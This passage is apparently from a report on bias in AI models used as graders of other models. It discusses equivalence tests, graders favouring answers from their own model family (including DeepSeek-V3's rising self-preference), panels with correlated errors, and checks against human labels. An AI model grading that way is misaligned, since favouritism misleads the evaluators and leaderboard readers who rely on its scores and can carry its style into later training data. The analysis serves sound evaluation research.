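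Very large samples have the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what models can report about their own computation, notes that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect too small to matter becomes statistically significant. An evaluator who excluded every grader with a statistically significant bias would keep some graders with harmful biases after small tests and reject some with harmless biases after large tests.

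### Showing that a bias is small

Equivalence testing replaces the question of whether a bias exists with the question of whether it is smaller than some stated amount. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses it to check whether a shrunken copy of a model performs as well as the original. For a grader, the procedure would be:

1. Before collecting data, choose a margin, the largest bias that would not matter for the purpose.
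2. Test whether the data rule out favouritism as large as the margin.
3. Test whether they rule out excessive harshness as large as the margin.
4. Accept the grader only if both tests succeed.

At the usual 5 percent level, this amounts to checking that the 90 percent interval lies entirely inside the margin. In the 250-sample example, that interval extends about 2.5 points either side of zero, so the grader would fail at a one-point margin even though its measured bias was zero. The evaluator would need about 4,800 samples to give a perfectly fair grader an 80 percent chance of passing. If only favouritism matters, and harshness towards relatives does not, step 3 is unnecessary and about 3,500 samples would be enough.

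The margin for an equivalence test has to depend on how the grade will be used. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, in which people rated whether pairs of answers were equal in quality, with 3 meaning "equal". With 250 pairs, every average was within 0.06 of 3. Ordinary tests found no significant difference, which by itself proved little, but the results also passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.30, set beforehand. That margin was reasonable for the researchers' purpose. On a similar five-point scale, however, Petrova and Burden found a difference of only 0.13 points between Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, so a grader could pass with the same margin and still be biased enough to reverse their order.

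Researchers disagree about what to do when no margin is obvious. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the tightest margin the data support, to avoid having to pick a threshold. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates similar margins but warns that a margin taken from the data only rules out larger effects and does not establish equivalence. Both practices are useful if the evaluator publishes the figure and readers compare it with their own needs. An evaluator who sees a bound of 2.9 points and then declares 3 points acceptable has not shown anything about fairness.

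*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* also notes that its bounds do not cover small effects that build up when a process repeats. Such buildup is a particular concern in training. A grader that scores its own family's style half a point too high may do little harm to one leaderboard, but if it chooses the training examples for several generations of models, each generation could show more of that style.

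### When a valid test stops being valid

A test result no longer applies once the developer updates the grader. DeepSeek-V3's self-preference rose so sharply between versions that a passing result for the earlier version would have misled anyone who relied on it for the later one. An evaluator can postpone the problem by using a downloadable model, whose weights stay fixed unless someone modifies them.

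Results on one set of tasks may also not hold on another. In the four-family tournament, the average lift was 7.7 points on prompts from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval but 3.9 points on prompts from WildBench, although all three contain general chatbot requests. The difference could be partly noise, but it is large compared with a one-point margin. A test that covers many tasks helps only if the result on the task that matters is not much worse than the average.

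The tester also has an interest in the result. A grader whose true bias is exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing an equivalence test by luck. If a developer runs five independent tests and publishes only the best, the chance of a pass rises to 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵). Registering the prompts, margin and number of attempts in advance and publishing every result would prevent this, but someone would have to check that the register is complete.

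### Putting the burden of proof on the user

A rebuttable presumption determines whether a grader stays when a test is inconclusive. Suppose a test estimates a grader's favouritism at 1 point, with an interval from −2 to 4. An evaluator who presumes fairness would keep the grader because the result is not significant, but one who presumes bias and requires proof that it is below 1 point would exclude the grader on the same result.

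A developer that wants its grader accepted benefits from a small, inconclusive test if the grader is presumed unbiased, and from a large, precise one if it is presumed biased. This is a strong reason to use an equivalence test, which presumes bias, when the developer supplies the evidence.

A stricter test costs more and rejects more fair graders. Suppose it costs 3 instead of the ordinary test's 1, misses 5 percent of serious biases instead of 20, and rejects 20 percent of fair graders instead of 5. In the safety-test case with a weak substitute, the strict test's expected cost is 13.0, slightly above the ordinary test's 12.5. If the harm from a biased grader doubles to 200, the expected cost is 14.5 for the strict test, 18.5 for the ordinary test, and 20 for exclusion. A rebuttable presumption is therefore most valuable when using a biased grader and losing a good one would both do great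 harm.

For such a rule to work, the evaluator would have to say which version, task and margin the approval covers, and withdraw the approval when any of them changes. The evaluator would also have to define what triggers the presumption. A shared company name is the easiest trigger to check, but unusually predictable text or similar mistakes could also count.

### Smaller remedies

An evaluator with a panel of three can replace only the grader related to the model being scored, using a reserve, and keep the other two. But related models are then scored by a different panel, which may be stricter or more lenient. To correct for this, the evaluator can have the reserve score all the models, find how far its scores differ on average from the original grader's on the unrelated ones, and subtract that difference from the reserve's scores. Adding this fourth grader raises the cost of grading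 by about a third if all four cost the same.

Disclosure takes even less effort, but readers can't learn the size or direction of any bias from a bare statement that Claude graded Claude. Awuni and colleagues recommend publishing more: how often verdicts change when the order of the answers changes, how predictable each contestant's text is to the grader, and how the results change with a different panel of graders. Readers can use the panel results directly, because if a model stays in first place under every reasonable panel, its connection to one grader matters little.

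### Checking graders against people

Some practitioners think a shared developer or lineage deserves little attention in itself. In *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (hamel.dev, 2025), the engineer Hamel Husain tells developers that the same model can usually do a job and grade it, because grading is a different, narrower task, typically a choice between pass and fail. He recommends starting with the most capable models, measuring how well the grader matches human labels on examples set aside for the purpose, and trying another model only if the match is poor, because adding a supplier can take a lot of work.

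He asks for both the share of good answers that the grader passes (the true positive rate) and the share of bad answers that it fails (the true negative rate). A useless grader can still have high overall agreement with people. If 95 of 100 answers are good, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 95 percent of the time and catches no errors.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's October 2026 guidance includes the same warning. Google recommends agreement measures that correct for chance, on which the grader that passes everything would score zero. It also advises evaluators to repeat each grading to check whether the score is stable, and to compare at least two models. Google acknowledges that graders may overrate models from their own family, but the recommendations Lagonsin describes are all forms of testing, and none bans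 related graders.

Husain's advice suits a developer that is looking for faults in its own product and loses money if the grader misses them. For a leaderboard or a published safety test, the evaluator also has to calculate separately how often the grader catches bad answers from related and unrelated models, because a good average can hide favouritism. Suppose a grader catches 90 percent of unrelated models' bad answers but only 70 percent of a relative's. If one fifth of the bad answers in the test come from the relative, the overall rate is still a respectable 86 percent.

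Testing a grader takes many human labels. A rate of 70 percent measured on 100 of a related model's bad answers has a margin of error of about 9 points. If a fifth of that model's answers are bad, people have to label about 500 to find those 100. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a model can replace a human annotator, has a version that requires the model to pass separately for each group of annotators. An evaluator could similarly require a grader to pass separately for each group of models it grades.

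*AltRA-Test* also shows a danger of requiring a grader to match people in every respect. Its basic test rejects a model that lowers the annotators' agreement by more than a set margin. When the researchers also rejected models that raised agreement by more than that margin, the pass rate for a better model fell from 98.4 to 3.0 percent. The second condition makes sense when human disagreement is informative, but otherwise it can exclude a grader for being too consistent.

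Human labels can correct a biased grader as well as expose it. Suppose a grader passes 90 percent of a model's 10,000 answers. People then mark a random 500 of these and pass 84 percent, while the grader passed 90 percent of the same 500. Subtracting the 6-point difference from the grader's overall pass rate gives a corrected rate of 84 percent. This removes the effect of the grader's leniency, whether it came from favouritism or something else. If the grader and the people disagreed on a tenth of the 500, the margin of error is about 2.8 points, compared with 3.2 for the human labels alone, so the grader adds only a little precision. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that a statistical correction based on a small set of human labels gave more accurate estimates than combining graders' votes.

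### Panels of graders

Using graders from several companies was an early answer to favouritism. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4 as the grader with a panel of three smaller models, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Cohere's Command R. The panel's ranking of chatbots correlated at 0.917 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4 alone, and the panel cost less than a seventh as much. In one question-answering test, each of the three models scored its own answers more generously, relative to human marks, than any other grader did. Pooling their votes reduced the spread of such errors.

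GPT-4 was a weaker baseline for the panel than its reputation suggested. Telling it not to overthink raised its agreement with people on one set of questions from 0.627 to 0.725, still below the panel's 0.763. The researchers also worked at Cohere, whose models were among both the graders and the models being graded, so their study had the kind of tie they hoped to reduce the influence of.

Later work has made panels look less independent than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. He counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the human majority, and calculated how many independent voters the panel was worth:

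effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ 4.13 ≈ 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent expected for independent voters with the same accuracy.

Company ties explained little of this. Graders from the same family had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for graders from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined graders from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best grader from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, so excluding a grader does not always make a panel less accurate.

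The best single grader matched or beat the whole panel on each dataset, but identifying that grader requires human labels. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity cannot fully explain them, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed. The number varies with the graders and the task. *RoPoLL* (2026) estimates a ceiling of 1.4 to 2 effective graders on its data, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates 3.5 for a panel of ten.

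A panel that dilutes one company's favouritism can still be badly wrong about which answers are correct if its graders share the same errors.

Shared errors undermine tests that count every vote as a separate observation. Ten graders marking 250 answers produce 2,500 votes but far fewer than 2,500 independent pieces of evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared two ways of counting votes in repeated samples of 100 pairs of answers. Treating every vote as independent gave a significant result in 79 percent of samples, while counting each pair once gave a significant result in 52 percent.

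Evaluators can build better panels by looking at graders' errors instead of who developed them. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) started with panels of the five or seven most accurate graders and replaced at most two, removing graders ranked in the top six for accuracy and adding ones ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panels' accuracy still rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the strong graders had been duplicating one another. Finding these swaps also required human labels.

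*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to correct graders without labels by pulling each one towards the consensus of ten. A small neural network compares the two answers being judged with the grader's own answer to the same question, then adjusts how much the grader's verdict changes each model's rating. This raised the average correlation between the graders' ratings and human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812. The plain average of the ten graders had a higher correlation, 0.89, so the method is most useful to someone who can run only one grader at a time.

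Agreement alone was a poor goal. When the researchers removed the comparison with the grader's own answer, the graders agreed with one another more, but their correlation with people fell to 0.510. The researchers concede that if most graders share a preference, such as for long answers, their consensus is only a "bias average". A method that pulls graders towards consensus could then penalise the one grader that was right.

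### When every available grader has a tie

Excluding a grader for a conflict of interest works only if a grader without that conflict can take over. In *Should AI Learn When to Recuse Itself?*, the blogger elmerdata compares AI evaluation with the review of grant proposals at the US National Science Foundation. Removing a reviewer who once worked with an applicant leaves a functioning panel, because the other reviewers have no such connection. But replacing one copy of a model with another does not remove the conflict, nor does any replacement when the whole pool of graders shares it.

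An evaluator can end up in this position if rivals also count as tied, if confidentiality leaves only the developer's own models, or if graders with no declared ties all prefer the same style.

The legal rule of necessity covers cases like these, but an evaluator seldom lacks alternatives as completely as a court does, because people can mark at least some of the answers and a weaker, unrelated model can mark the rest. The obstacle is usually cost, so an evaluator who pleads necessity should say how much the alternatives would have cost and how much accuracy they would have lost. Otherwise, evaluators could plead necessity just to use the most convenient grader.

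elmerdata argues that necessity makes openness, written reasons and a route of appeal more important. He also proposes that people define the classes of conflict in advance and check for them outside the model, since a model's own report of a conflict is the weakest safeguard. For AI graders, that would mean publishing the verdicts and reasons, letting outsiders challenge individual grades, and leaving the final decision to a named person.

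Human marking of a random sample is the strongest safeguard. When the graded model is as capable as any grader, however, no method of correcting a grader can cut the number of human labels required by more than half, according to a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that Kohli cites. An evaluator who would need 8,600 human labels to reach the desired precision without a grader would still need at least 4,300 with the best possible correction. A tied grader therefore saves the least human work on the newest models, which also have the fewest capable outsiders to grade them.
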